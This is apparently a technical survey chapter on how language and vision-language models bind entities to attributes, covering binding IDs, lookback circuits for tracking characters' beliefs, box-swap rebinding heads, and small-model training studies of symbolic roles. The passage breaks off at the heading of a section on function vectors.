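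Blocking shows which route information takes, but not what a head matches along it. Feng and Steinhardt had speculated that some attention heads compare binding labels. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) developed a method to look for such comparisons. They average the query–key products for keys that share one feature with the query, do the same for keys that don't share it but are otherwise alike, and subtract the second average from the first. The difference gives the directions through which that feature affects attention. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B, they found a small set of such directions for binding features. The method only tests features the researcher chooses in advance, so it can miss others that a head also matches on.

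### Abstract symbols or order labels

Binding IDs may work like the variables x and y in algebra, which have no content and can stand for anything, or they may just mean "first" and "second". The IDs transfer between tasks and keep working when the content changes, which supports the symbolic reading. Feng and Steinhardt also built new IDs by mixing the differences between existing ones, and these worked too, as long as the two IDs in a text were far enough apart.

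Position independence doesn't rule out the order reading, because the researchers moved the activations after the model had already attached the labels, and a label that means "first" would survive the move. They also estimated each label by averaging over pairs at the same place in many texts, which would capture a marker of order equally well. Dai and colleagues point out that the two readings coincide whenever each entity has one attribute and the pairs come in sequence.

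To separate order from binding, Dai and colleagues rewrote their lists with no relation between the items and boxes, as in "the bell and Box F are scattered around". The values of each item and box along the order direction were still strongly correlated, only slightly less than before. The direction therefore mainly encodes order, whether or not the text binds the two words. This is evidence about what the activations contain, not about how the model retrieves pairings, because the rewritten text has no pairings to retrieve.

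Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, gives causal evidence for the order reading. Zhou measured how the model's state at the end of a prompt changes when the question switches from one fact in a list to another, and averaged this change over many lists. Adding the average change to a question about a new list of four facts, with new names and contents, made the model answer from the intended fact in 84% of cases in Qwen2.5 7B, 54% in Gemma 3 4B and 36% in Llama 3.1 8B. Adding random changes of the same size almost never did.

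The count follows the order of facts rather than names. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact. In at least 96% of such cases in each model, the state after a question about someone like Carol was closer to the average for the fact's position than to the average for the name's. In Qwen, a change chosen by the order of facts produced the intended answer 65% of the time, while a change chosen by the order of names never did. To count this way, a model must already have grouped the words into statements.

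One running count is not enough when a text gives several kinds of facts about each person. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) describes a grid in which each attribute has a cell with an entity index and a relation index. Patching activations within the grid's subspace changed the models' answers accordingly. Zhou similarly found that for facts such as "Alice loves Bob", the state depends on both the fact and whether the question is about who loves or who is loved.

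Reading the labels as markers of order explains more of the evidence than reading them as symbols, although they do ignore content, as symbols would. True symbols would stay distinct no matter how many a text needed, but these labels become harder to tell apart in the middle of long lists, much as the inhibition channels of GPT-2 Small do when a list grows. Order does not fully explain retrieval either. Zhou's vectors fail in most Llama cases, and the lexical and reflexive signals are not content-free labels. All of these tasks state each pairing once and leave it fixed, so they do not show how a model changes a binding after an event. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) investigates when the labels arise in training by swapping labels on entities that were not used to estimate them.

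### Binding in images

Vision-language models, which take images as well as text, face the same problem when they must distinguish a red square and a blue circle from a blue square and a red circle. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, found that Qwen2-VL-7B labels each object by its location in the image. When the model describes an object, one set of heads, mostly in layers 18 to 21, computes the object's location. Another set, mostly in layers 21 to 27, uses that location to retrieve the colour and shape. Swapping the location components of two objects' keys from layer 21 onward made the model name the other object's colour in 93–99% of cases.

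According to *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026), most of this ordering information comes from the image encoder, and the language model adds a weaker signal of its own. Amplifying these representations corrected binding errors on natural images.

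## How bindings are followed and updated in a story

Characters in a story move things, swap them and don't always see what others do, so a model has to combine a pairing with a later event or with what one character knows.

### An entity-tracking circuit for an unchanging scene

An early head-by-head account of entity tracking left events out. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, gave Llama-7B descriptions of seven boxes, such as "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", followed by "Box F contains the". Using path patching, they found 72 heads that work as a relay:

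1. Structure readers, active at the first mention of F, collect information from that statement.
2. Position detectors, active at the F in the final sentence, pick up the statement's position.
3. Position transmitters bring this position to the last token.
4. Value fetchers use it in their queries, attend to "apple" and raise its logit.

The role of the structure readers is the least certain, because the researchers inferred it from attention patterns alone. They had causal evidence for the two groups of position heads. Patching in these heads' outputs from a prompt whose answer was the third object moved the model towards the third object in the original list.

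The circuit alone matched the full model's accuracy of 66%, compared with 14% for guessing. The same heads recovered at least 88% of the accuracy of three fine-tuned versions of the model. Two of these versions, trained on arithmetic, reached 82%, and copying their value fetchers' outputs into the original model raised its accuracy to the same level. Fine-tuning seems to have strengthened the existing circuit and added heads with the same functions.

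### Pointers, addresses and payloads

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, describe a more general pattern, which they call the lookback mechanism. It has four parts:

- The **source reference** is a label that the model creates at an early token, such as "first character".
- The **address** is a copy of that label at the token where the needed information is.
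- The **payload** is the information itself, stored in the same residual stream as the address.
- The **pointer** is another copy of the label, at a later token where the model needs the payload.

A head at the later token builds its query from the pointer and its keys from the addresses:

`score = (W_Q · pointer) · (W_K · address)`

`retrieved = W_O W_V · payload`

Where the pointer matches an address, the attention score is high, so the head attends to that position and its OV circuit brings the payload forward. A lookback copies the label to two places, the position that holds the payload and the one that will need it, whereas an induction circuit copies information about a token only to the position after it. Prakash and colleagues suggest that training might favour lookbacks because the model processes a story before the question appears, so it helps to store information under an address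 that any later question can use.

### Bob's beer and Carla's coffee

In one of their stories, Bob grabs a bottle and fills it with beer, then Carla grabs a cup and fills it with coffee. The prompt asks, "What does Carla believe the cup contains?" It also explains that characters know only what they did or saw, and that the answer is otherwise "unknown". In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the model reaches "coffee" in these stages:

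1. It labels Bob, the bottle and beer as the first of their kinds, and Carla, the cup and coffee as the second. These ordering IDs work like the order labels of Dai and colleagues. The characters and objects carry them in layers 20–34.
2. Copies of the character's and object's labels reach the drink. In layers 33–38, the token "coffee" holds the address "second character, second object" and the payload "second drink".
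3. The question's "Carla" and "cup" pick up the same labels and pass them to the last token, where they serve as a pointer. The pointer matches the address at "coffee", and the model retrieves the payload "second drink". This is the binding lookback.
4. "Second drink" now serves as a pointer itself. Between layers 52 and 56, it matches the label at "coffee" and brings back the word. This is the answer lookback.

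If this account is right, the last token should hold the drink's place in the story's order between layers 34 and 52, but not yet the word for the drink. To test this, Prakash and colleagues wrote another story in which Carla goes first and fills the cup with tea, and copied the activation at its last token into the model's run on the original story. After layer 56, the patch made the model answer "tea" in all 80 cases. In layers 34–52, it made the model answer "beer", which is the right answer to neither prompt. The patch had carried "first drink", and beer is the first drink in the original story.

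To test the binding lookback, the researchers swapped the order of the two sentences but kept the same drinks. They patched in each drink's activation from its copy in the reordered story. This left the word unchanged but exchanged the labels, and in layers 33–38 it switched the answer to the other drink. Exchanging the labels on the characters and objects did not switch the answer when the model could recompute the drink tokens, because the address and pointer changed together and still matched. When the researchers froze the drink tokens, only the pointer changed, and the answer switched. If the model had merely lost the information, the results would not have differed between these two cases.

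### What one character can see

The sentence "Bob can observe Carla's actions" should change what Bob believes about the cup from "unknown" to "coffee". Prakash and colleagues patched activations from a story with this sentence into one where Bob could not see Carla. Patching the visibility sentence worked in layers 10–23, and patching the question and answer tokens worked after layer 31. Between those layers, patching worked only when done in both places. A lookback would explain why both were needed, since changing only the address or only the pointer breaks the match. The payload is less certain, but results from blocking attention to earlier sentences suggested that it contains the ordering ID of the character being watched.

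Prakash and colleagues found the same stages in Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, but in these two models they patched only whole activations, not the smaller subspaces they had isolated in the first model. They used only stories that the models answered correctly, and most smaller models could not do the task reliably. With three characters, Qwen used the same two lookbacks when nobody could see anyone else, but none of the three models consistently solved the version in which someone could. In preliminary tests on BigToM, a benchmark with more varied stories, the stages again appeared in similar layers of Llama-3-70B, but the subspaces that carried the pointer were very different from those in the restaurant stories. The model may therefore follow the same procedure in different kinds of stories but use different vectors to implement it.

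Bob's belief in these stories follows from what he did or saw. A text can also state a belief outright, as in "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) found that stated and inferred beliefs use largely the same subspace, but that a stated belief enters it without a lookback. Changing what a character saw altered inferred beliefs in 99% of cases and barely affected stated ones. Editing the shared subspace changed answers about reality roughly as strongly as answers about belief, so the subspace does not mark a colour as believed or real. Another set of directions, at the question, selects whether the model reads out the believed colour or the real one. Steele and colleagues did not test whether this selector works as a pointer, since they edited the residual stream and not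 the queries and keys.

### Updating at the swap or at the question

No event in the restaurant stories undoes an earlier pairing. Oh and Demberg (2026) added an event that does in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*. In their example, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. The prompt then includes an instruction to swap the items in Boxes S and R, and the model has to name the item in Box R.

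A model could update the whole state at the swap, so that its activations pair R with the sock and S with the rabbit before any question arrives. Or it could keep the original pairs and apply the swap only when a question names a box. Oh and Demberg call this retrieval-conditioned rebinding. In terms of binding IDs, let R and the rabbit have ID 0, S and the sock ID 1, and T and the toy ID 2. If the text swaps the boxes with IDs i and j, the model remaps the ID k of the box in the question:

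`ρ(k) = j if k = i;   i if k = j;   k otherwise`

A question about R starts from ID 0. The rule changes 0 to 1, and the model retrieves the sock, which has had ID 1 from the start. For T, the ID stays at 2 and the answer is the toy.

Oh and Demberg looked for evidence in Gemma 2 9B by patching the residual stream between prompts that differed in one box or object. Information about the sock went directly from the first mention of "sock" to the end of the prompt, but it should have passed through the tokens for Box R if the swap had written a new pairing. Information about the boxes mattered mainly from the swap sentence onward.

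They also patched the full stop after the swap. If the complete updated state were stored there, the patch would have changed the answers about all three boxes, but it affected only the box that the original question named. Patching the final colon had a stronger effect on every box. The colon result is weak evidence by itself because the model predicts the answer from that position. An updated state could also be spread over several tokens instead of being stored at the full stop.

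Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, looked for such a state with linear probes, simple classifiers used to read information from activations. Their prompts put objects into boxes, removed them and moved them. At the last token in CodeLlama-13B, probes were nearly 90% accurate at detecting whether an object was in the box named in the question, where chance is about 50%. Probes for the location of every object mentioned in the text were less than 30% accurate, where chance is about 12%. The researchers also could not read the updated contents of a box from the sentence that changed them. They conclude that the model collects the relevant statements in parallel once the question has identified the box.

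Information can be present even when a probe fails to find it. *Written as a Record, Read as an Address* (2026) reports that a separately trained reader can recover a record from the tokens describing an operation, although the base model does not retrieve the new state from those tokens. This is compatible with rebinding at the question, because rebinding concerns the information the model uses.

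### The heads that redirect retrieval

Oh and Demberg used path patching to find the heads involved, guided by the four-group circuit from Llama-7B, and added a fifth group. They then pruned heads that contributed little. The table lists the groups in the order information passes through them, with the number of heads left in each instruction-tuned model.

| Group and proposed role | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
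|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding anchors: write which box is which | 0 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Swap position transmitters: carry this along the swap | 1 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Position updaters: attend to the box that now matters | 9 | 18 | 5 | 4 |
| Dereferencers: use the new binding to direct retrieval | 17 | 29 | 20 | 25 |
| Answer retrievers: attend to the object and raise its logit | 11 | 19 | 13 | 8 |
| Heads kept, of all heads | 38 of 672 | 83 of 768 | 42 of 672 | 40 of 1,024 |
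| Accuracy of the full model | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| Accuracy of the circuit | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy of random heads | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.38 |

Accuracy here is how often the right object has the highest logit among the three candidates, so random heads do no better than guessing. In Gemma 2 9B, the circuit is right almost as often as the full model but by a much smaller margin, averaging 2.76 logits against the full model's 8.87.

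Pruning removed every binding anchor from Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.2 3B. Oh and Demberg point out that removing a head's output leaves the rest of the residual stream intact. Earlier components may already have put the binding information there, or other heads may carry it. These models may also have no separate anchoring step. Gemma 2 9B has only one transmitter, so that end of the chain seems sparse.

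The evidence for the dereferencers is stronger. Oh and Demberg wrote a prompt that lists Box S first, with an egg, and Box R second, with a tree. After the swap, Box R holds the egg, so the model must read from the first place in the list. They copied only the dereferencers' attention patterns at the final colon into the run on the original prompt, where the first object is the rabbit. The logit of "rabbit" rose by 6.79, compared with 2.17 when they did the same with the answer retrievers. In a control, the other prompt changed the objects but kept the boxes in their original order, and the logit of its answer, "egg", rose by 0.26. That control is fairly easy to pass, since attention patterns carry little information about the words in another prompt, so the large rise for "rabbit" is stronger evidence that the dereferencers determine where the model reads.

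### Different signatures in Gemma and Llama

If dereferencers compare binding IDs, the colon's query should contain the ID that the model is looking for, and the keys of the boxes and objects should contain theirs. Oh and Demberg estimated each ID's average query and key over 100 prompts, and used the differences between averages to change ID i into ID j. Changing the query or the keys alone should redirect attention, while changing both should restore the match. They measured this effect:

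`ΔR = change in log(attention to ID j / attention to ID i)`

| What the intervention changes | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query, in a random direction | −0.28 | −0.12 | −0.10 | 0.17 |
| Query | 2.66 | 0.26 | −0.46 | 0.18 |
| Keys | 2.08 | 0.29 | 1.32 | 1.20 |
| Query and keys | −0.12 | −0.04 | 1.69 | 0.98 |

Gemma 2 9B fits the prediction well. A ΔR of 2.66 means the ratio of attention rose about 14-fold. Changing both sides cancelled the effect. Changing the keys only at the box labels shifted attention but not the answer, while changing them at the objects shifted both.

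In the Llama models, changing the keys redirected attention but changing the query had little effect, so Oh and Demberg conclude that the keys carry most of the binding information. But every attention score also depends on a query, and they acknowledge that the averages may have missed a query signal that is nonlinear or spread over several subspaces. Lee and colleagues did find directions in Llama 3.1 8B through which binding features affect both queries and keys. The effects in Gemma 3 12B are also small, so the contrast between the two families depends largely on one Gemma model.

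### Several changes in a row

Oh and Demberg's prompts are short templates with lettered boxes, single-token objects and one relevant swap. Gemma 2 9B gave consistent results with five boxes and a distractor swap, but a chain of swaps is harder. Suppose the text swaps the contents of R and S, and then those of S and T. Box T now holds the rabbit, which started in R. To find it by remapping, the model must undo the later swap first, going from T to S and then from S to R. If it applies the swaps in text order, it ends at S and gets the sock instead. Prompts with only one relevant swap can't test whether a model gets this order right.

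*(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) found that transformers trained specifically on permutations, such as swaps, learn to combine them across successive layers, but left open whether models do this for situations in ordinary language. Tang and colleagues saw no sign of it in CodeLlama-13B, where a box's earlier contents did not appear in earlier layers than its final contents. They suspect that naming the objects in the text lets a model avoid step-by-step updates.

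This shortcut causes errors when a prompt removes something. For "Put the watch into Box 1", CodeLlama-13B transmits positions through much the same subspace as it does for the initial description, but partly through different heads. For "Remove the jar from Box 2", it marks the jar as removed, and the mark that affects the answer does not depend on the box. Tang and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would drop objects from the wrong box. With a hat in Box 3 and the instruction "Remove the hat from Box 0", CodeLlama-13B wrongly omitted the hat from the contents of Box 3 in 84% of cases, and Llama-3.1-70B did so in 49%. Erasing the mark in a single layer restored the hat in 66% of CodeLlama's failures and 59% of Llama's. The effect resembles copy suppression, but the researchers could not trace it to particular heads.

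When a text removed an object and later put it back, CodeLlama-13B still omitted the object in 62% of cases, and Llama-3.1-70B in only 1%. Erasing the mark fixed only 24% of CodeLlama-13B's failures, probably because the model also had to work out the order of the two events.

An old binding can interfere even when nothing marks it for removal. *When Context Changes* (2026) repeatedly assigned new values to the same variable among unrelated lines. Qwen2.5-7B was nearly perfect without the reassignments, but its accuracy fell as the number of old values grew, even though the texts stayed the same length. Of its 333 errors, 331 were earlier values of the right variable. We would expect such errors if a model keeps old bindings and must choose among them when questioned, but the error counts alone do not identify the mechanism.

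## What makes variable binding emerge in training

The binding mechanisms described so far were found in fully trained models, which leaves open how they formed and whether they depend on the design of attention or on the data. Retraining a large language model dozens of times to find out is impractical, so researchers train small models from scratch on artificial tasks. This lets them control all the data and inspect checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training.

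### Following a chain of assignments

In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a transformer on programs like this one, shown here on a single line:

`a = 5     d = 2     b = a     c = b     #c:`

The last item is a query for the value of c. The model has to go from c to b, from b to a, and from a to 5, and ignore d. The real programs had 16 assignments and a query. The relevant chain took one to four steps, and the other chains were distractors, some of which branched off the relevant one. The model had 12 layers with eight heads each and was trained on 450,000 programs.

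The model learned in three phases. For the first 800 training steps it learned only that the answer is a digit, and its accuracy of about 12% was hardly better than guessing. Accuracy then jumped to 56% because the model started answering with the number on the first line or, failing that, the second. This shortcut works fairly well because the procedure for generating programs favoured long chains, and long chains tend to start early. Accuracy began to rise again around step 14,000 and eventually passed 99.9%, whatever the length of the chain. Five more runs from different random starting weights went through the same phases.

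To see how the trained model finds the answer, Wu and colleagues changed the number at the start of the chain, for example from 5 to 7, and patched activations from the changed program into the original one. In the example, the value would appear first at the 5, then at the "a" in `b = a`, then at the "b" in `c = b`, and finally at the query. Patching single heads showed which ones move the value. Head 6.5, with some help from 7.7, makes the first move along the chain. Heads 7.2, 8.3 and 9.4 make the next two, and three heads in layer 11 bring the value to the last token. Head 8.3 takes part in two moves, so the model seems to represent the value similarly at each stage.

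Variable names and numbers occupy separate parts of the residual stream. Wu and colleagues identified 10 directions that predict the number on a line and 26 that predict the variable's name. Swapping only the number directions between two programs had the intended effect 92% of the time, and swapping only the name directions worked 87% of the time. They found no sign of a complete table of current values, which matches the box-tracking experiments on CodeLlama. Linear probes recovered the values of assigned variables no more than 31% of the time.

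The trained model still uses the shortcut when the answer is on the first line of a program with a chain of several steps, sending the number straight to the last token in an early layer. It uses the slower route along the chain only where the shortcut would fail. Relying on the shortcut makes the model less accurate on programs of unfamiliar length. If the answer is on line 1, accuracy drops sharply for programs with fewer than 14 or more than 17 lines, but it stays high if the answer comes later.

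When the answer was beyond the first two lines, the model also handled chains of up to 13 steps, though it had trained on no more than four. The head-by-head account can't explain this, because a 12-layer model that follows roughly one step per layer, starting in layer 6, doesn't have enough layers for 13 steps. The model must shorten long chains in some way that the patching did not reveal.

Wu and colleagues report in an appendix that their early experiments used programs with shorter chains or fewer distractors, which the models solved through shortcuts without learning to follow variables.

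### Binding that feeds arithmetic

A model often has to do something with a value once it has found it. Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026), in *Assign and Add*, combined variable assignment with addition modulo 59, in which sums wrap round to 0 at 59. A prompt might assign 1 to c, 17 to f and 42 to a, and then ask for f + 19, which is 36. Their transformer had only two layers, one head in each, and an MLP in the second layer alone. At this size they could read most of the mechanism from the weights:

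1. In layer 1, each assigned number attends to the variable just before it, so the position of 17 now also holds a record of "f". At the end of the prompt, the "=" token attends to the two items in the sum and collects "f" and 19.
2. In layer 2, the "f" in the query at "=" matches the "f" in the key at 17. The head brings back 17, together with the 19 that the prompt gives directly.
3. The MLP receives the sum of the two numbers' value vectors and computes the answer.

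The first two steps are a modified induction circuit, which passes 17 to the MLP as an input instead of promoting it as the next token. The MLP receives nearly the same vector whether the prompt contains 17 + 19 or f + 19, so one addition circuit handles both. When Exoo and colleagues isolated that circuit and fed it the value vectors of every possible pair of numbers, it was right 99.94% of the time. Its neurons respond to each number n according to a cosine wave, cos(2πkn/59 + α), which suits modular arithmetic. Earlier work on modular addition found the same solution.

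This division of labour lets the model handle combinations it has never seen. The researchers withheld about 30% of the number pairs from training in every form, so if 1 + 3 was missing, c + 3 with c = 1 was missing too. They also kept some variables out of the first place in the sum and others out of the second. The model scored 99.4% on the missing pairs and 99.6% on the missing placements. For this, the training data had to include at least a quarter of all number pairs and at least one sum of two variables for every five sums of plain numbers.

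The model learned addition first and had nearly mastered sums of plain numbers by step 5,000. Between steps 5,300 and 5,400, "=" began to attend to variables as well as numbers in layer 1, the matching of variable names in layer 2 became sharp, and accuracy on sums with variables jumped. One of the withheld placements lagged until about step 15,000 because "=" still attended too weakly to that variable.

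Exoo and colleagues offer a mathematical reason for this order. They took a simplified model in which addition and the first layer already work, and calculated how the first training update on sums with one variable would change the query–key weights of layer 2. When there are far more numbers and positions than variables, the largest term is:

`Σ_v (W e_v)(W e_v + p)ᵀ`

Here e_v is the embedding of variable v, W is the OV matrix of layer 1, and p marks the position of "=". Each term raises the attention score when the query and key contain the same variable. Once the MLP can add, attending to the right number immediately improves the answer, so strengthening this match lowers the training loss. The calculation takes the first layer as given, although the real model had to learn it too. The detailed analysis of the weights covers a single training run.

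### Roles that any token can fill

In many patterns, a variable is an unnamed role, such as "the first item", that any word can fill. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) studied such roles in Llama 3 70B. Each prompt gave two examples of a pattern and the start of a third, for instance "cat dog cat", "sun map sun", "pen key". This pattern is ABA, so the answer is "pen". Under the other pattern, ABB, it would be "key". The model was right 95% of the time, even though the tokens were random and familiar word associations couldn't help.

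The account has three stages, each with its own type of attention head:

1. **Symbol abstraction heads**, in early layers, work at the third item of each example. They attend back to the earlier item that matches it, and pass on where that item stood rather than which word it was. The output therefore marks the third item as an A or a B.
2. **Symbolic induction heads**, in middle layers, work at the end of the prompt. They attend to the third items of the examples and predict which role comes next.
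3. **Retrieval heads**, in later layers, attend to the word that fills this role in the unfinished example and raise its logit.

The main test uses two prompts with the same answer but different patterns. The answer is "pen" both for "pen key" after ABA examples and for "key pen" after ABB examples. Suppose we patch a head's output from the ABB prompt into the ABA prompt. If the output carries the word "pen", the answer should stay the same. If it carries the role B, the model should answer "key", which is wrong for both prompts. Patching heads in the early and middle layers had the second effect. To find the retrieval heads, Yang and colleagues kept the pattern the same and swapped the two words of the last example, so that a patch carrying the word would change the answer.

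Ablating the highest-scoring heads of any one type quickly drove the probability of the right answer to zero. When low-scoring heads from the same layers were ablated as a control, it took nearly all the heads in the model to have the same effect. The outputs of the abstraction and symbolic induction heads differ mainly by role but keep some trace of the particular word, so the roles are not perfectly abstract.

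Symbolic induction heads are mostly different from the induction heads described earlier. Across all heads, symbolic induction scores barely correlate with induction scores (r = 0.13). They correlate much more strongly (r = 0.82) with how much a head contributes to a function vector, a compact signal of the task that the examples demonstrate. Yang and colleagues conclude that symbolic induction heads and function vector heads are essentially the same. But they measured both on the same ABA and ABB patterns, so the overlap could be smaller on other tasks.

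### Training on more varied data

Li and Webb, in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, asked what makes such roles form. They trained transformers of GPT-2 Small's design from scratch on a shorter version of the task, with one complete example and two further tokens:

`A₁ B₁ A₁ A₂ B₂ → A₂     (ABA)`

`A₁ B₁ B₁ A₂ B₂ → B₂     (ABB)`

Three heads near the start of the model passed the tests for symbol abstraction heads. They attend from the third token to its match, and their outputs depend on the pattern much more than on the tokens. *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models* similarly reports that two layers are enough for a small model to learn abstract templates.

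To measure how far a model relies on roles, Li and Webb swapped them, much as Feng and Steinhardt had swapped binding labels. They averaged the residual stream z at the third token over many ABA prompts, which gives a vector e_A for each layer, and over matching ABB prompts, which gives e_B. In a new ABA prompt they then changed the third token's stream in every layer at once:

`z → z − e_A + e_B`

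The tokens stay the same, but the third is now marked as a B. The flip rate is the share of prompts on which the model switches to the exact answer the other pattern would give. A model that had memorised facts about particular tokens should not make this switch.

The flip rate rose with the variety of the training data on each of the four measures they tried:

| What varied | Least varied data | In between | Most varied data |
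|---|---|---|---|
| Number of training examples | 200: near 0% | | 100,000 or more: 100% |
| Share of tokens confined to one role | all: near 0% | | none: 98% |
| Size of the vocabulary | 50: 0% | 100: 5% | 500 or more: close to 100% |
| Number of patterns, with a vocabulary of 100 | 2: 5% | | 10: 95% |

With only 200 examples, the model never learned to do the task on new prompts, so it had no general mechanism, symbolic or otherwise, for the swap to act on. The second row is much better evidence, because those models were nearly always right on prompts like the ones they trained on. If "dog" only ever appears as an A, a model can identify the pattern as ABA when "dog" comes third, without comparing it to anything. Li and Webb tested for this shortcut by reversing the tokens' roles after training. When every token had been confined to one role, models with a vocabulary of 100 failed but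 models with a large vocabulary still succeeded, presumably because comparing two tokens is easier to learn than a separate fact about each of thousands of tokens.

The last row changes both the number of patterns and their length. The two patterns are three tokens long, while the ten patterns, such as ABABA and ABCCC, are five. Longer patterns might encourage a model to compare tokens even if there were only two patterns.

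For these comparisons, the researchers recorded the flip rate as soon as a model reached 95% accuracy. When models with a vocabulary of 50 or 100 trained far beyond that point, their flip rates rose sharply too. These models had first learned a solution based on simple token statistics and only later one based on roles. Varied data therefore made the role-based solution appear sooner, but at least with small vocabularies, it did not determine whether that solution appeared.

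Model size had a similar effect. With a vocabulary of 50, the 12-layer transformer had a flip rate of 0% when it first became accurate. A transformer with two layers and two heads per layer had a flip rate of 96%, although it needed more training to become accurate. Li and Webb suggest that the small model lacks the capacity for the statistical solution and so learns roles directly. Changing only the size of the network, on the same data, changed the flip rate almost as much as changing the vocabulary did, which is hard to reconcile with their summary that data diversity, not architecture, is the primary driver.

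### The case for queries, keys and values

Attention looks well suited to binding because a head matches on keys but retrieves values. Yang and colleagues suggest that this separation of keys from values, along with the dot product that compares queries with keys, might help roles to form.

Traylor, Merullo and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations*, trained a model that learned to use the separation. Their task comes from research on human working memory, which distinguishes an input gate, controlling what enters memory and where, from an output gate, controlling what is read out. At each step, the model had to judge whether a symbol matched the one in a named register, and follow an instruction to store the new symbol there or ignore it. A two-layer transformer with no MLPs learned to do this perfectly. In its second layer, the keys acted as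 the input gate. Steps marked "store" received 86.8% of the attention and steps marked "ignore" received 0.4%. Changing one "store" to "ignore" in the keys alone moved attention away from that step in every test. The queries acted as the output gate, selecting the register to read.

Dhayalkar (2026), in *Attention as Binding*, makes a broader claim, that attention approximates a vector-symbolic architecture. This is an older scheme for storing structures in vectors of fixed size. To store two pairs, each with a role r and a filler f, one multiplies within the pairs and adds the results:

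`m = r₁ ⊗ f₁ + r₂ ⊗ f₂`

`r₁ ⊗ m = f₁ + noise`

In the simplest version, every entry of r is 1 or −1 and ⊗ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Multiplying r₁ by itself gives a vector of ones, so multiplying the stored sum by r₁ recovers f₁. The other pair turns into noise if the two role vectors are nearly unrelated. On this reading, keys are roles, values are fillers, a query is the cue that retrieves a filler, and the residual stream is the sum that holds many pairs in one vector. Dhayalkar extends the reading to other designs, including Slot Attention, which learns a few "slot" vectors that bind to the features of different objects.

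The analogy plausibly explains one kind of failure, because roles that are too similar interfere with each other, and order labels do become harder to tell apart in the middle of long lists. But attention never multiplies a key by its value. It keeps the two together by computing them from the same position, and the binding labels that Feng and Steinhardt found are added to the content instead of multiplied by it. Dhayalkar proposes ways to measure how closely a head fits the scheme but reports no measurements, so for now the analogy is only a way to describe attention and generate predictions.

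### Changing attention or removing it

None of this shows that binding requires attention. Li and Webb tested that by altering the transformer and repeating the role swap on ABA and ABB prompts, with a vocabulary of 10,000:

| Network | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 100% |
| Separate MLP weights for every position | 100% |
| One matrix for queries, keys and values | 100% |
| A small network in place of the dot product | about 90% |
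| Plain MLP with no attention | 100% |

The plain MLP received all the tokens as one long vector. It reached 100% accuracy in all five runs, and its flip rate fell in the same way as the transformer's when more of the tokens were confined to one role. It took roughly 40,000 training steps to become accurate, compared with roughly 20,000 for the transformer.

Li and Webb found the same on a binding task with inputs such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the answer is "tall". Here they swapped the labels of the two pairs at the final name, and both the transformer and the plain MLP switched to the other attribute every time. The transformer switched only 44% of the time when each token could serve only as an entity or only as an attribute, and 23% of the time with a vocabulary of five.

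These results rule out a strong form of the architectural view, in which separate queries, keys and values are necessary for any representation that works like a role. They are less of a problem for a weaker form, because the tasks hardly need what attention provides. The pattern task requires matching the third token to an identical one, which a head with a single matrix for queries and keys can do easily because identity is symmetric. Every item also has a fixed position, so a plain MLP can learn to compare the third token with the first two and then output the fourth or the fifth, using separate weights for each position. It doesn't need to look anything up at an address that changes from one prompt to the next.

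### What a matching flip rate proves

A high flip rate shows that the network stores information about the pattern separately from the tokens, and that its answer depends on this information. It does not show that the network attaches a role to each token. In the pattern task, the third token is an A whenever the pattern is ABA and a B whenever it is ABB, so "this token is a B" and "the pattern is ABB" carry the same information. Swapping the two averages would work equally well on a model that stored only which pattern was present.

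This is a bigger problem for the plain MLP, which has no separate stream for each token. In the transformer, the swap can change the third token's stream alone, but in the MLP, Li and Webb added the difference to the whole hidden vector at every layer. The result fits a general switch as well as a role. They acknowledge that it is an open question how an MLP implements the mechanism.

The small transformers have symbol abstraction heads like those of Llama 3 70B, but Li and Webb did not find the symbolic induction and retrieval heads that follow them in Llama. Instead, the residual stream at the last position contains both tokens of the unfinished example, each in its own subspace. Over the following layers, a rotation that depends on the pattern moves the correct token into the subspace that determines the output. To support this, Li and Webb trained a linear classifier to identify the answer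 token in ABA prompts, then tested it on ABB prompts. In layers 0 to 4, it kept picking the token with the same role as the ABA answer, which is wrong for ABB. From layer 7 on, it picked the right one. These results confirm that the information changes form midway, but nobody intervened on the rotation itself. Li and Webb suspect that training on more patterns, with more uncertainty about which one applies, would produce the missing heads.

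Tasks where the location of the value varies would be a harder test for networks without attention. In Wu and colleagues' programs, the value can be on any of 16 lines, and Exoo and colleagues inserted random padding to stop their model from relying on fixed positions. A plain MLP might still learn such tasks with enough data, but it would have to learn the same matching separately for many pairs of positions, whereas an attention head uses one set of weights for all of them.

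## Function vectors: how they are extracted and what they represent

A function vector is a sum of attention-head outputs that makes a model perform a task when added to the model's activations. The task is usually a short mapping from an input to an output, such as a word to its opposite or a country to its capital. A model can infer such a mapping from a few examples in the prompt, with no change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. A function vector is an attempt to isolate what the model has inferred. In Llama 3 70B, the heads that predict the next role in an ABA or ABB pattern also tend to contribute strongly to function vectors.

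### From prompts to a vector

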